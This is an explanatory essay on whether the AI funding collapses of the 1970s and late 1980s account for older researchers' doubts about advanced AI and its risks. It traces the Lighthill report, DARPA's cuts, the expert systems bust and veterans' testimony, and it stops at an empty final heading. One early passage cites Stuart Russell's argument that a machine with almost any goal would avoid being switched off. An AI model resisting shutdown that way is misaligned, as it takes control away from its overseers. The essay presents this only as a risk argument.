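# Do the AI winters explain why older AI researchers doubt claims about advanced AI and its risks?

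## What is the generational explanation?

People who work in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether machines will soon match human ability and whether such machines would be dangerous. The generational explanation traces part of this disagreement to when a researcher entered the field. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, each time after years of confident forecasts. According to this explanation, researchers who lived through a collapse developed a lasting distrust of grand claims about AI, including the claim that advanced AI is near and could cause a catastrophe. Researchers who trained during the boom in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on large amounts of data, didn't develop this distrust because they have only seen the field grow.

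### AI winters and hype aversion

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after the field fails to meet high expectations. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. AI researchers coined the term in 1984, by analogy with "nuclear winter", while funding was still flowing into the field. In a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) recounts that senior scientists on a panel that year warned colleagues about what might follow the boom in expert systems, programs that applied the rules of human specialists to a narrow task.

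Writers date the winters differently. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts the first from the mid-1970s to 1980 and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column on the field's history in Communications of the ACM, puts the AI winter in the 1990s and early 2000s. The choice of dates affects who counts as a survivor, because a student who began a doctorate in 1996 would have started after both of Senator's winters but spent the whole degree in the winter the column describes.

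Hype aversion is a settled distrust of sweeping claims about AI and a reluctance to make them. According to Senator, the most obvious lesson of the expert systems bust is that AI researchers "should be careful about our claims". A text on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's website, written when neural networks were becoming fashionable after expert systems, includes the weary line "With every bust there is a new boom". The attitude persists in the current boom. In *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, Barfield (2025) reported that many researchers regard company leaders' talk of imminent superhuman AI as "marketing spin".

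Researchers can be reluctant to discuss AI risk without doubting that it is real. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists several objections to discussing AI risk, including the argument that public discussion might bring on another AI winter. A researcher could accept that argument and keep quiet while privately expecting dangerous machines within a decade, and an observer who saw only the silence would mistake this person for a skeptic.

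### Doubt about timing and doubt about danger

Surveys of researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that match or beat people at most or all work, though definitions vary. Timeline skepticism is the belief that AI matching human ability is far off or will never come. Risk skepticism is the belief that advanced AI, even if it comes, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or that its risks do not merit attention now.

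The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, quotes prominent examples of each. Andrew Ng compared worry about superhuman AI to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars", which is mostly a point about timing. Russell replies that if astronomers detected an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in, an argument that does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. Russell replies that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards.

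So a person can think HLMI is a century away and still want preparation to begin, or expect it within five years and think people will control it easily. But people often hold both doubts, because believing that HLMI is far off is a convenient reason not to worry. Yampolskiy's list of objections begins with "Too Far", and the reply there is that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the machines.

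Older researchers who remember a run of failed forecasts have an obvious reason to doubt the next one, but it is much less obvious why that memory should reassure them about how a superhuman machine would behave once it existed.

### The causal chain

Spelled out, the explanation has four links.

1. **Exposure.** The researchers in question were working or training in AI when funding collapsed, and the collapse touched them.
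2. **Lesson.** They concluded from it that grand claims about AI do not deserve trust.
3. **Transfer.** They extended that conclusion to claims about human-level AI and its dangers.
4. **Contrast.** Researchers without the exposure lack the distrust.

The generational explanation applies to a researcher only if exposure, lesson and transfer all hold for that person, so it can describe a minority even if each step is plausible. For example, if each held for seven researchers in ten, independently of the others, all three would hold for only about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

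Funding cuts in a researcher's own country, laboratory and subfield would be evidence of exposure to an AI winter if the researcher depended on the money at the time. A steady budget would count against it. The date a researcher entered the field is a poor substitute for these funding records, because one standard history, as Muehlhauser notes, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for AI, although the British government had by then withdrawn support from AI research at all but two universities.

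The best evidence that the collapse taught researchers caution is testimony from the period itself, in which they name it as their reason before they have any position in today's debates to defend. Researchers who drew a different lesson, such as that the field had backed the wrong method, would count against this explanation. So would doubts from before the collapse, and there were plenty. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field, in which 42% thought computing systems with adult human intelligence were more than 50 years away and another 32% said 20 to 50 years. The survey came a year before the Lighthill report, on which the British government based its cuts. The respondents had already seen some disappointment, such as the US government cancelling its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966.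 But long timelines were evidently common before the first winter began, by most datings.

A researcher disappointed by the 1980s bust would have to generalize from "this software will not make money" to "machines will not match people soon", and then to "machines that match people will not do great harm". Muehlhauser thinks the hype of the 1980s was mainly about commercially useful expert systems and hardly at all about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of HLMI or something like it between 1971 and 1992. The link between the winters and doubts about risk would be stronger if skeptics brought up the winters unprompted when asked about catastrophe. It would be weaker if people who distrust the promises still fear the technology, as Russell does. In The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing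 louder throughout the AI industry*, Russell recalls the 1980s collapse, when the systems "were not making any money", and warns that investors could flee again. Yet Russell wrote in 2019 that success in AI research in its current form could be catastrophic for humanity. Senator also asks for measured claims but declines to rule out that larger models will reach artificial general intelligence. Senator names a threat to humanity as the danger if they do, but thinks a tamer outcome is far more likely.

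Testing the generational explanation requires asking the same question, in the same year, of people who entered the field at different times. If newcomers are as doubtful as veterans, the link between generation and doubt fails. Senator observes that current discussion shows "minimal awareness" of earlier booms and busts, and IEET's *AI is So Hot, We Forgot All About The 'AI Winter'*, an article based on an interview with the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, includes a similar remark. Both remarks are about knowledge of history, though, which is only loosely tied to distrust. A student who has never heard of the Lighthill report may still think a chief executive is exaggerating. Distrust may also pass from teacher to student. Muehlhauser's sense is that the failure of the early hype "stuck with the field thereafter". If so, people who arrived in the 1990s could have picked up the caution without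 having lost a grant.

### Cohort, age and period

Suppose a survey finds that people in their eighties throw away less food than people in their thirties. The older group may have learned to save food under rationing and kept the habit. That would be a cohort effect, a lasting difference that comes from when people were born or, in a profession, when they entered it. Or people may become more careful with food as they age, whatever their childhoods were like, in which case today's thirty-year-olds will waste less in fifty years. That would be an age effect. If food prices doubled next year and everyone began to save leftovers, that would be a period effect, a change that affects people of all ages at the same time.

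The generational explanation attributes older researchers' doubts to their cohort, but a similar explanation attributes them to age. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of *Human Compatible* opens, half-jokingly, with Clarke's First Law, according to which a "distinguished but elderly scientist" who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. That law applies to scientists in any field, whether or not its funding ever collapsed. Period effects also occur in AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites evidence that the release of ChatGPT changed how survey participants saw progress toward human-level intelligence. Cohort and age are hard to separate statistically because, in any one year, the people who entered the field earliest are mostly also the oldest. A researcher who started a PhD at 23 in 1989 turned 60 in 2026, while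 one who started at the same age in 2013 turned 36.

Researchers fall into three groups by when they entered the field. Winter-era researchers began before about 1990. Deep-learning-era researchers began after 2012, the year a breakthrough in image recognition started the present boom. The middle group entered from 1990 to 2012 and fits neither half of the generational explanation. These researchers arrived too late to be disappointed by the expert systems boom, but many of them started out when AI had a bad reputation. Senator describes an AI winter as a time when researchers avoid the term "AI" in proposals and write "machine intelligence" or "decision support" instead. The middle group should mostly lack hype aversion if it requires personal disappointment, but should have it about as strongly as winter-era researchers if working in a field with a bad reputation is enough.

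Experiences also differ within the oldest group. A scientist who began in 1960 could have made the early forecasts and watched them fail, while one who began in 1985 saw a few years of the second boom and then the bust.

### Who offers the explanation

The generational explanation mostly appears in pieces, as a passing remark. The fullest version is in Muehlhauser's study, which concludes that few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, in part because many had learned from the failure of the earlier optimism. Muehlhauser quotes Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, in which older researchers who had seen their own schedules fail "cautioned their younger colleagues against overclaiming" in the early 1980s. Drew McDermott, who moderated the 1984 panel, spoke of "deep unease" among those who had been around for more than about four years. These passages describe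 a split between veterans and newcomers, but they concern forecasts and commercial promises, and nobody in them dismisses a danger. Muehlhauser's conclusion is about experts in general, so it describes a period effect as much as a cohort effect.

*Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, an article about Russell, does discuss worries about AI's risks. According to its abstract, sluggish progress, especially during the AI winter, "made such worries seem far-fetched". This attributes the doubt to slow progress rather than to a learned distrust of claims. If slow progress made the worries fade, they should return once progress is fast, for veterans as well as everyone else, whereas a generational habit of distrust would persist.

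One version of the explanation reverses the generations. A passage that Santilli reproduces on a personal website blames the field's earlier history for making mainstream researchers wary of "over-grand ambition". It cites Nilsson, an older researcher, who complains that concern for "respectability" has stultified some researchers and turned them toward modest aids to human thought. The winters may well have made the field cautious, but in Nilsson's account the cautious researchers are later colleagues, not the generation that made the original promises.

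Writers explaining risk skepticism mostly give causes other than the AI winters. Russell suspects "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against perceived attacks. Yampolskiy lists causes including conflicts of interest, ignorance of the literature and expertise in the wrong subfield, and mentions fear of a new winter only as a reason for silence. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness", a habit of thought that can affect people of any age. These explanations are judgments, and leaving out the winters does not refute their influence. In the 2025 survey data, the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, but causation could run either way, since people seldom read up on a danger they have already dismissed.

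Russell's observation about timing poses a problem for the generational account. A major report on AI's prospects to 2030 described superhuman robots as probably not "even possible", and to Russell's knowledge this was the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly taken such a view. The report came during very rapid progress, decades after the collapses. A defender of the account could answer that researchers who distrust grand claims have little reason to speak up until someone makes one, and few people were making them in 1995.

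### Causes and reasons

Talk about the AI winters tends to confuse what caused a belief with whether the belief was justified. People can use the same story to discredit older skeptics as still hurt by the winters, or to credit them as having seen all this before. Either way, they judge a claim about AI by the biography of the person who doubts it. Russell's article also takes up both questions, answering the skeptics' arguments on their merits and then guessing at their motives.

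Explaining why someone doubts a claim doesn't settle whether the doubt is sound, as the case of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus shows. Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report, before either winter, from a background in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. Muehlhauser expected little from a critic who had written a dissertation on Heidegger, but after reading the report he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Dreyfus's training explains why he looked for those faults, but not whether the programs had them. Similarly, a funding collapse might fully explain why a researcher distrusts forecasts of HLMI, but whether the distrust is sound would still depend on how much past failures reveal about present methods. The confidence of someone who has known only the boom is also shaped by experience and needs the same scrutiny.

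## What happened to AI funding in the 1970s and late 1980s?

A funding collapse can only have made researchers more cautious if it affected them. Historians agree that AI funding fell sharply in the late 1980s. They disagree about the 1970s, when British researchers clearly lost support but the field as a whole may have kept growing.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's leading AI group began in 1963 at the University of Edinburgh under Donald Michie. The theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory joined him from Cambridge in 1967. Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while the newcomers wanted to use computers to study the mind, and they quarrelled. Jim Howe, who took over Gregory's group when Gregory left in 1970, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that news of the quarrels reached the Science Research Council,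 the department's main sponsor. The council responded by asking the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review the field. According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council also had a financial motive, because it doubted that British AI was delivering what it had promised, and the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers.

Lighthill had no background in AI and spent 39 working days on the review. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses archival records to show that the council steered the supposedly independent review from the start. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, so his verdict on AI was partly a judgment of its style of research.

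In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), which he called a "highly personal view", Lighthill divided the field into three. He approved of work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He opposed the work between them, labelled "Building Robots", which aimed at a general science of machine intelligence. One of his technical complaints was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program that chooses among ten moves at each step faces 100,000 sequences after five steps and ten billion after ten. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore fail on a slightly bigger one, and a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time.

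Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly afterwards, according to Bushell. Howe remembers a "massive loss of confidence in AI" that lasted a decade among British academics, and a milder loss in the United States.

AI research continued at Edinburgh. In 1974 the university merged most of the work into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, which began teaching undergraduates and produced an influential version of the programming language Prolog. Lighthill claimed in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes that the reorganization after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". But he was hardly a neutral judge, and two other reviewers had just recommended a substantial upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. By Howe's count, the department had four academic staff when new money arrived in 1983. That is a very small number for a place that Williams,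 in *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, calls one of the few AI centres in the world around 1970.

Even at Edinburgh, where Lighthill's report did the most damage, the three founders working in AI in 1973 did not all suffer personally. Gregory had left for Bristol with money from the Medical Research Council. Longuet-Higgins, who publicly sided with Lighthill, held a Royal Society professorship until he retired in 1988. Michie ended up in a small separate unit and was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

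### Tighter military money in America

American AI depended heavily on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In the 1960s the agency reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, the historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). ARPA gave this money without formal competition or asking for specific results. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, barred the agency from funding work that did not directly serve military needs. ARPA became DARPA, with a D for "Defense", and attached more conditions to its grants.

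Some careers changed direction as a result. According to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Peter Hart worked on a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute until the ARPA money ran out, then moved into expert systems. Richard Gabriel, a programmer who later founded a software company, had an office at MIT's AI laboratory in the early 1970s. In *AI* (2024), a talk on the field's history, Gabriel recalls that when the first winter began, the laboratory's director suggested following David Waltz, a new graduate, to the University of Illinois. Waltz and Gabriel went there to try to build an AI laboratory.

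Gabriel believes that Lighthill's criticism influenced DARPA. Haigh thinks it is unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial British laboratory led to cuts abroad, since the American law had its own cause. A researcher who lost a grant because Congress distrusted the Pentagon had less reason to blame AI's broken promises than one whose sponsor cut funding after reading Lighthill.

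### Was there a first winter?

MIT lost Gabriel when he moved to Illinois, but his move started AI research there. Haigh argues that the field as a whole spread to new universities in this way, and that the "first AI winter" never happened.

The main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what people usually call the darkest years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM itself grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also looked at Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often phrases occur in a large collection of books. Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s,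 supposedly a golden age, then rose steadily through the 1970s.

Haigh accepts that DARPA's cuts hurt a few elite laboratories. But the staff and graduates of those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so people came to treat their troubles as the whole field's. Haigh thinks the story of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries, including Wikipedia's, than from scholarly history.

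This argument is weakest where it infers funding from membership. An interest group can grow while grants shrink, because joining costs little and students or programmers in industry can join without doing funded research. Haigh gives no yearly figures for ARPA's spending on AI, so the size of the laboratories' losses is unclear. Membership of an American society is also weak evidence about Britain, where Howe saw the damage as an insider. Some people in Britain were already calling the years after Lighthill an AI winter by about 1990, so the British memory of one predates Wikipedia.

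Still, Haigh's figures are a serious problem for the generational explanation. At least 2,259 of SIGART's 3,500 members in 1978, or about 65%, had joined since 1973. They would now count as winter-era researchers, yet they saw their specialty nearly triple in size during the supposed winter. The explanation fits researchers at the elite laboratories better, and they were unusually prominent. Six of the nine invited papers at the main international AI conference in 1977 came from Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Herbert Simon, or Simon's academic descendants. The AI textbooks that Haigh found from 1971 to 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford. So the 1970s cuts could have shaped the views of many well-known figures, and perhaps of their students, without affecting most people working in AI at the time.

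### The expert systems boom

The second collapse followed a commercial boom in expert systems. An expert system combines if-then rules with an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to a case. Gabriel gives an example from MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections: if a bacterium is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is evidence of strength 0.6 (where 1 is certainty) that it is bacteroides. A "knowledge engineer" wrote such rules by interviewing experts, running drafts on test cases, and going back to the experts when the program made a mistake. Because the engine did not depend on the subject, a company could also sell it without rules, as a "shell" for customers to fill with their own.

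Firms had good reason to be interested in expert systems, since many relied on ageing specialists and heard that the systems could replace them as they retired. There was also a famous success in XCON, which began with 480 rules and worked out how to configure computers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator puts typical estimates of investment in expert systems at around $1 billion for 1985 alone. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most closely associated with the technology, insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional, and cofounded three companies.

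Founders also gave investors inflated forecasts. Gabriel, who started a company in 1984 to sell the programming language Lisp, remembers working out with a cofounder "the most outrageous predictions of market sizes that didn't revolt us as scientists". The company needed a lot of venture capital, and a modest forecast would not have raised it.

Governments joined in because they feared falling behind. Japan had announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build computers that people could address in ordinary language and that could perform 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second. Feigenbaum campaigned for a national response in the United States, warning that Japan would overtake America in computing as it had in television manufacturing. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, Britain began the Alvey program, and Europe set up the ESPRIT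 research program. American companies also formed a research consortium to counter Japan. It came to host Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand, which its leader, Douglas Lenat, estimated would take about 2,000 person-years.

This created jobs for researchers. Under Alvey, Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. According to Haigh, anyone in America who could claim a few months' experience of AI could find well-paid work. Senator recalls an assumption in articles of the time that AI scientists were so scarce they could choose among sponsors.

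### How the boom ended

Buyers were the first to be disappointed by expert systems. The systems were brittle, meaning they gave unreliable answers when a case fell at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. They also could not learn, so people had to update the rules by hand whenever products or procedures changed. Firms that had bought the software to depend less on experts then had to hire specialists to maintain it. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems and their rules. Few companies could afford this, especially while a shortage of AI specialists kept wages high.

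Companies selling shells, which were expert systems without any knowledge in them, had a related problem. The knowledge was the expensive part, and Senator observes that customers wanted finished systems for their own industry. Some market researchers had forecast annual AI sales of $4 billion by 1990, but by then estimates had dropped to hundreds of millions at most.

Meanwhile the hardware business collapsed. Most AI programs were written in Lisp, which ran best on specialized computers from Symbolics, Lisp Machines Incorporated and Texas Instruments. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market and could improve them faster. Companies such as Gabriel's made versions of Lisp that ran on these ordinary machines. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* treats this as the main cause of the crash, because expert systems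 that needed special hardware couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. But cheap hardware alone would have helped expert systems if customers had still wanted them, so the cost of maintaining rules better explains why demand didn't move to the new machines.

The Strategic Computing Initiative went wrong for a different reason. DARPA had won support for it in Congress by promising military applications, and the plan assumed that existing methods in vision, language and expert systems would work at large scale once computers improved. Speech recognition made good progress, but other projects disappointed, and budget cuts under President Reagan added to the pressure. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the program's showpiece, a self-driving land vehicle, and its leaders then redirected computing research toward high-performance numerical computing. Japan's Fifth Generation project continued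 into the early 1990s and finished without achieving its original aims. Haigh notes that the whole sequence closely followed the worst case the 1984 panel had sketched.

### How long the slump lasted, and who felt it

In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. By 2010, mentions of AI in Google's collection of books had dropped to less than a third of their peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, from 1995 to 2010. Based on this evidence, Haigh describes a two-decade slump, longer than the one Senator describes, which ended in the mid-1990s.

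The drop in conference attendance probably exaggerates the damage to research, however. The conferences of the mid-1980s had started to resemble trade shows, and salespeople and corporate buyers would have been the first to stop coming. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left in large numbers for other parts of computer science. A joint curriculum published in 1991 by the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computing student should study. But grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

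The bust was hardest on people without secure jobs. A student who began a PhD in 1986, when attendance peaked, would have finished around 1991 and looked for work in a shrinking field. A professor who already had tenure in 1986 might have lost some grants and consulting income but little else. This is a problem for the generational explanation, which is usually about eminent older scientists, because many of the most eminent already had secure jobs.

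Company staff had a harder time. None of the four leading expert systems firms that Senator follows exists today, but Carnegie Group survived until a British company bought it in 1998, Inference Corporation until it was sold in 1999, Teknowledge into the late 2000s, and IntelliCorp until it sold its assets in 2019. Cyc continued after moving to a private company in 1994. Much rule-based software also survived under other names. Companies rebranded it as "business logic" in the 1990s, and Oracle built rule processing into its databases. For some of the programmers who wrote these products, the main change during the winter may have been what their software was called.

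Funding trends also differed by place. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Edinburgh also did well. In 1989 it and other universities won one of Britain's major new research centres, for the study of human communication, and its AI department had about 60 PhD students. A researcher who arrived at Edinburgh in 1984 could have missed the British slump of the 1970s and seen little of the later American one.

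### The neural network drought

Neural network researchers went through a separate slump at a different time. A neural network learns by adjusting numerical weights on the connections between simple units, whereas the symbolic AI of MIT and Stanford relied on explicit rules and logic. Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early network, the Mark I Perceptron, with military funding in the late 1950s.

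In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which gives a yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding layers removes the limitation, but researchers at that time had no good method for adjusting the weights in them. *AI winter* reports that major funding for neural networks was hard to find through the 1970s and early 1980s.

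This drought covered years when SIGART was growing fast and continued into the expert systems boom. Students at the time could easily have never learned about neural networks. Patrick Winston's AI textbook, the most widely used of the 1970s, never mentioned them, and Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. The revival came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to train multilayer networks with backpropagation, which works backward from an error in the output to find how much each weight contributed. Conference attendance also peaked that year, so neural networks were recovering just as expert systems began to fail.

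The revival did not make neural networks mainstream. According to IEEE Spectrum, neither neural networks nor symbolic AI was fashionable in academia by the 1990s. Haigh, who studied AI at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, remembers more enthusiasm. Two of the seven members of the AI group there worked on neural networks, and the group's professor counted them among AI's few "islands of success". Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun worked, developed networks that read handwritten digits, and in 1996 the technology went into commercial machines for processing cheques. Even so, Haigh agrees with the journalist Cade Metz that neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

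The neural network researchers affected were also a different group, many of whom worked in psychology, physics or electrical engineering and so did not rely on AI budgets. Their most effective critics were other AI researchers, not government reviewers or disappointed customers. Rosenblatt's early publicity had given people reasons to distrust hype, but those who kept working on neural networks afterwards saw leading experts write off a method that later succeeded. If experience shapes judgment as the generational explanation implies, this group should have learned to distrust confident dismissals at least as much as confident promises.

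### Which researchers lost what

A few researchers escaped both slumps because their employers didn't call their work AI. From the 1970s, IBM paid a group under Fred Jelinek to build a statistical speech recognition system trained on large amounts of text. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and by about 1992 similar methods had displaced hand-written rules in research on language processing. Members of the group worked in the winter era, but they saw their approach succeed during the supposed winter years.

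The table shows what each group of researchers experienced and what they should have concluded if the generational explanation is right. The conclusions in the last column are predictions, which the researchers' own testimony may or may not support.

| Country and subfield | Entered | What happened | Predicted lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, machine translation | Before 1966 | Funding dried up after a critical official report in 1966 | Distrust promises about language |
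| Britain, robotics and general AI | Before 1973 | Basic research lost money and standing for about a decade | Distrust grand aims, or distrust outside reviewers |
| United States, elite military-funded laboratories | Before about 1973 | DARPA attached more conditions and ended some projects | Promise sponsors less |
| United States, AI at other universities | 1973 to about 1980 | The community grew quickly, then boomed | Little distrust before the late 1980s |
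| United States, expert systems and Lisp companies | Late 1970s to 1987 | Sales and investment collapsed from about 1987 | Strong distrust of commercial claims |
| United States and Britain, AI students and postdocs | Mid-1980s | Grants and openings became scarce as they finished training | Distrust booms, including the academic kind |
| Several countries, neural networks | 1960s to early 1980s | Money was scarce until the mid-1980s and status low until the 2010s | Distrust hype, but also expert dismissals |
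| United States, statistical speech recognition at IBM | 1970s and 1980s | The company kept paying and the method succeeded | No special distrust |
| South Korea, AI generally | Late 1980s | Funding and publications rose | No special distrust |
| United States and Britain, AI generally | 1990 to 2012 | They joined a field with a poor reputation and saw no crash | Caution only if they absorbed it from colleagues |
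| Most countries, deep learning | After 2012 | Money and interest grew | No distrust |

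## What do researchers who lived through it say they learned?

The veterans who left the fullest written record distrusted grand claims about AI before funding fell in the late 1980s, or soon after it began to fall. This fits poorly with the second link in the causal chain, that the collapse taught researchers to distrust such claims. Their writing fits better with the view that years of work on problems that turned out to be very hard made them distrustful, and that the collapse then seemed to confirm their doubts.

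### The 1984 panel

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case set five years ahead, in which DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed because its self-driving vehicles didn't work, the Japanese government had given up on the Fifth Generation project, every start-up had failed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He did not think this, or "even a milder version of it", very likely, but he wanted the field to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

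McDermott attributed the unease to researchers who had been in AI for "more than the last four years or so", which means since before about 1980. The crash of the late 1980s can't have caused a mood that people already had in 1984. The cuts of the 1970s could have, but they don't match his four-year cutoff well. Someone who entered the field in 1978 would have been in the uneasy group despite arriving after Congress restricted ARPA and Britain acted on the Lighthill report. Commercial money started to arrive roughly four years before the panel, so the cutoff separates people who had worked on AI before the boom from people who came with it, whether or not the first group had ever lost a grant.

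Nobody in the printed discussion mentions Lighthill. Chandrasekaran, a panelist from Ohio State, mentioned the failure of machine translation, but only to say that AI now had sturdier foundations. An audience member said that a DARPA project on speech understanding, which ran from 1970 to 1975, had ended in a severe retrenchment. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, who was not at the agency then, had heard that it sacrificed the project to newer interests and kept most of its AI program intact. These remarks are some evidence that researchers remembered the cuts of the 1970s, but they seem to have remembered them as the end of particular projects.

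Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the panel's audience that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had said to him, "you're promising too much". Schank had answered that the problems were fun and that ten years would probably be enough. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that even fifty years might be too few. Schank was describing what he had learned from a failed forecast before anyone was arguing about today's AI. He learned it by failing to solve the problems, and his account doesn't mention any funder.

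Schank complained that the field's expectations were "too low", because researchers had stopped trying to understand intelligence and were building products instead, although he had just founded an educational software company himself. He had plenty of distrust for the field's promises but very little doubt about its goal. The generational explanation tends to treat these as one attitude.

Other panelists were calmer. Chandrasekaran had been frightened five years earlier, when AI people went around talking about cloning the human mind, but he now expected "an AI dusk" in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had developed the XCON system, described four kinds of mistaken expectation and argued that customers who held them would become better informed and keep paying. Ohlander predicted a shakeout among companies but thought government money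 would continue. John McDermott's argument looked much too hopeful within a few years. But in 1984 experienced people disagreed about whether hype was even dangerous, so long experience of the field did not reliably make people alarmed about it.

### An earlier call for discipline

Drew McDermott had been asking for discipline since the mid-1970s. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery", and criticized researchers' bad habits. One was the use of "wishful mnemonics", which meant giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who does this assumes what needs to be proved. McDermott suggested renaming the main loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some of the work of understanding. The computer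 scientist Mitchell (2021) quotes the passage on wishful mnemonics at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Another bad habit, according to Ireson-Paine's summary in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, was acting as though finding the faults in version one of a program were as good as having written version two.

The paper came out in April 1976, three years after Lighthill's report and in the middle of what many call the first winter. McDermott may well have had outside critics in mind, since he wrote that the field had been "very defensive" about the charge of crackpottery. According to Ireson-Paine, though, McDermott blamed the decline in standards on hacker culture combined with the need to explore weird ideas, and admitted to the same mistakes. McDermott also advised researchers to be strict about what a given program does, which is narrower than a general distrust of AI and leaves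 open what later programs might do. He even defended weird ideas as "the only way to make progress".

So a norm against overclaiming had appeared in print well before the expert systems boom. But McDermott both wrote the 1976 paper and opened the 1984 panel, so the two are better evidence that his view was steady than that the field shared it.

### Dropping the name

McDermott's worst case included researchers hurriedly renaming their projects, and some people in the room had already begun to do this. An audience member from a large company said its four-person AI group now preferred "knowledge systems" to "expert systems" and was "trying to drop the term 'AI'", so that nobody would expect too much. A mathematician who remembered the glut of mathematics PhDs in the late 1960s advised young AI researchers to be ready to call themselves computer scientists.

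Mitchell, who finished a PhD in 1990, remembers being advised to keep the term "artificial intelligence" out of job applications. Mitchell also recalls that people in machine learning, which grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s, were often quick to distinguish their work from AI, by then a discredited field. Senator similarly remembers proposals that used the term "decision support".

These stories are good evidence of exposure to the slump, the first link in the chain, but much weaker evidence that anyone came to doubt AI. Applicants who leave a word off a job application are responding to what employers believe, not necessarily to their own doubts. Two decades of describing their work as less ambitious may gradually change what researchers think it is for and make talk of general intelligence embarrassing. The slump could plausibly have led to a lasting attitude this way, even among people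 who arrived in the 1990s. But neither Mitchell nor the other veterans whose recollections follow describe this happening.

### Three veterans on the present boom

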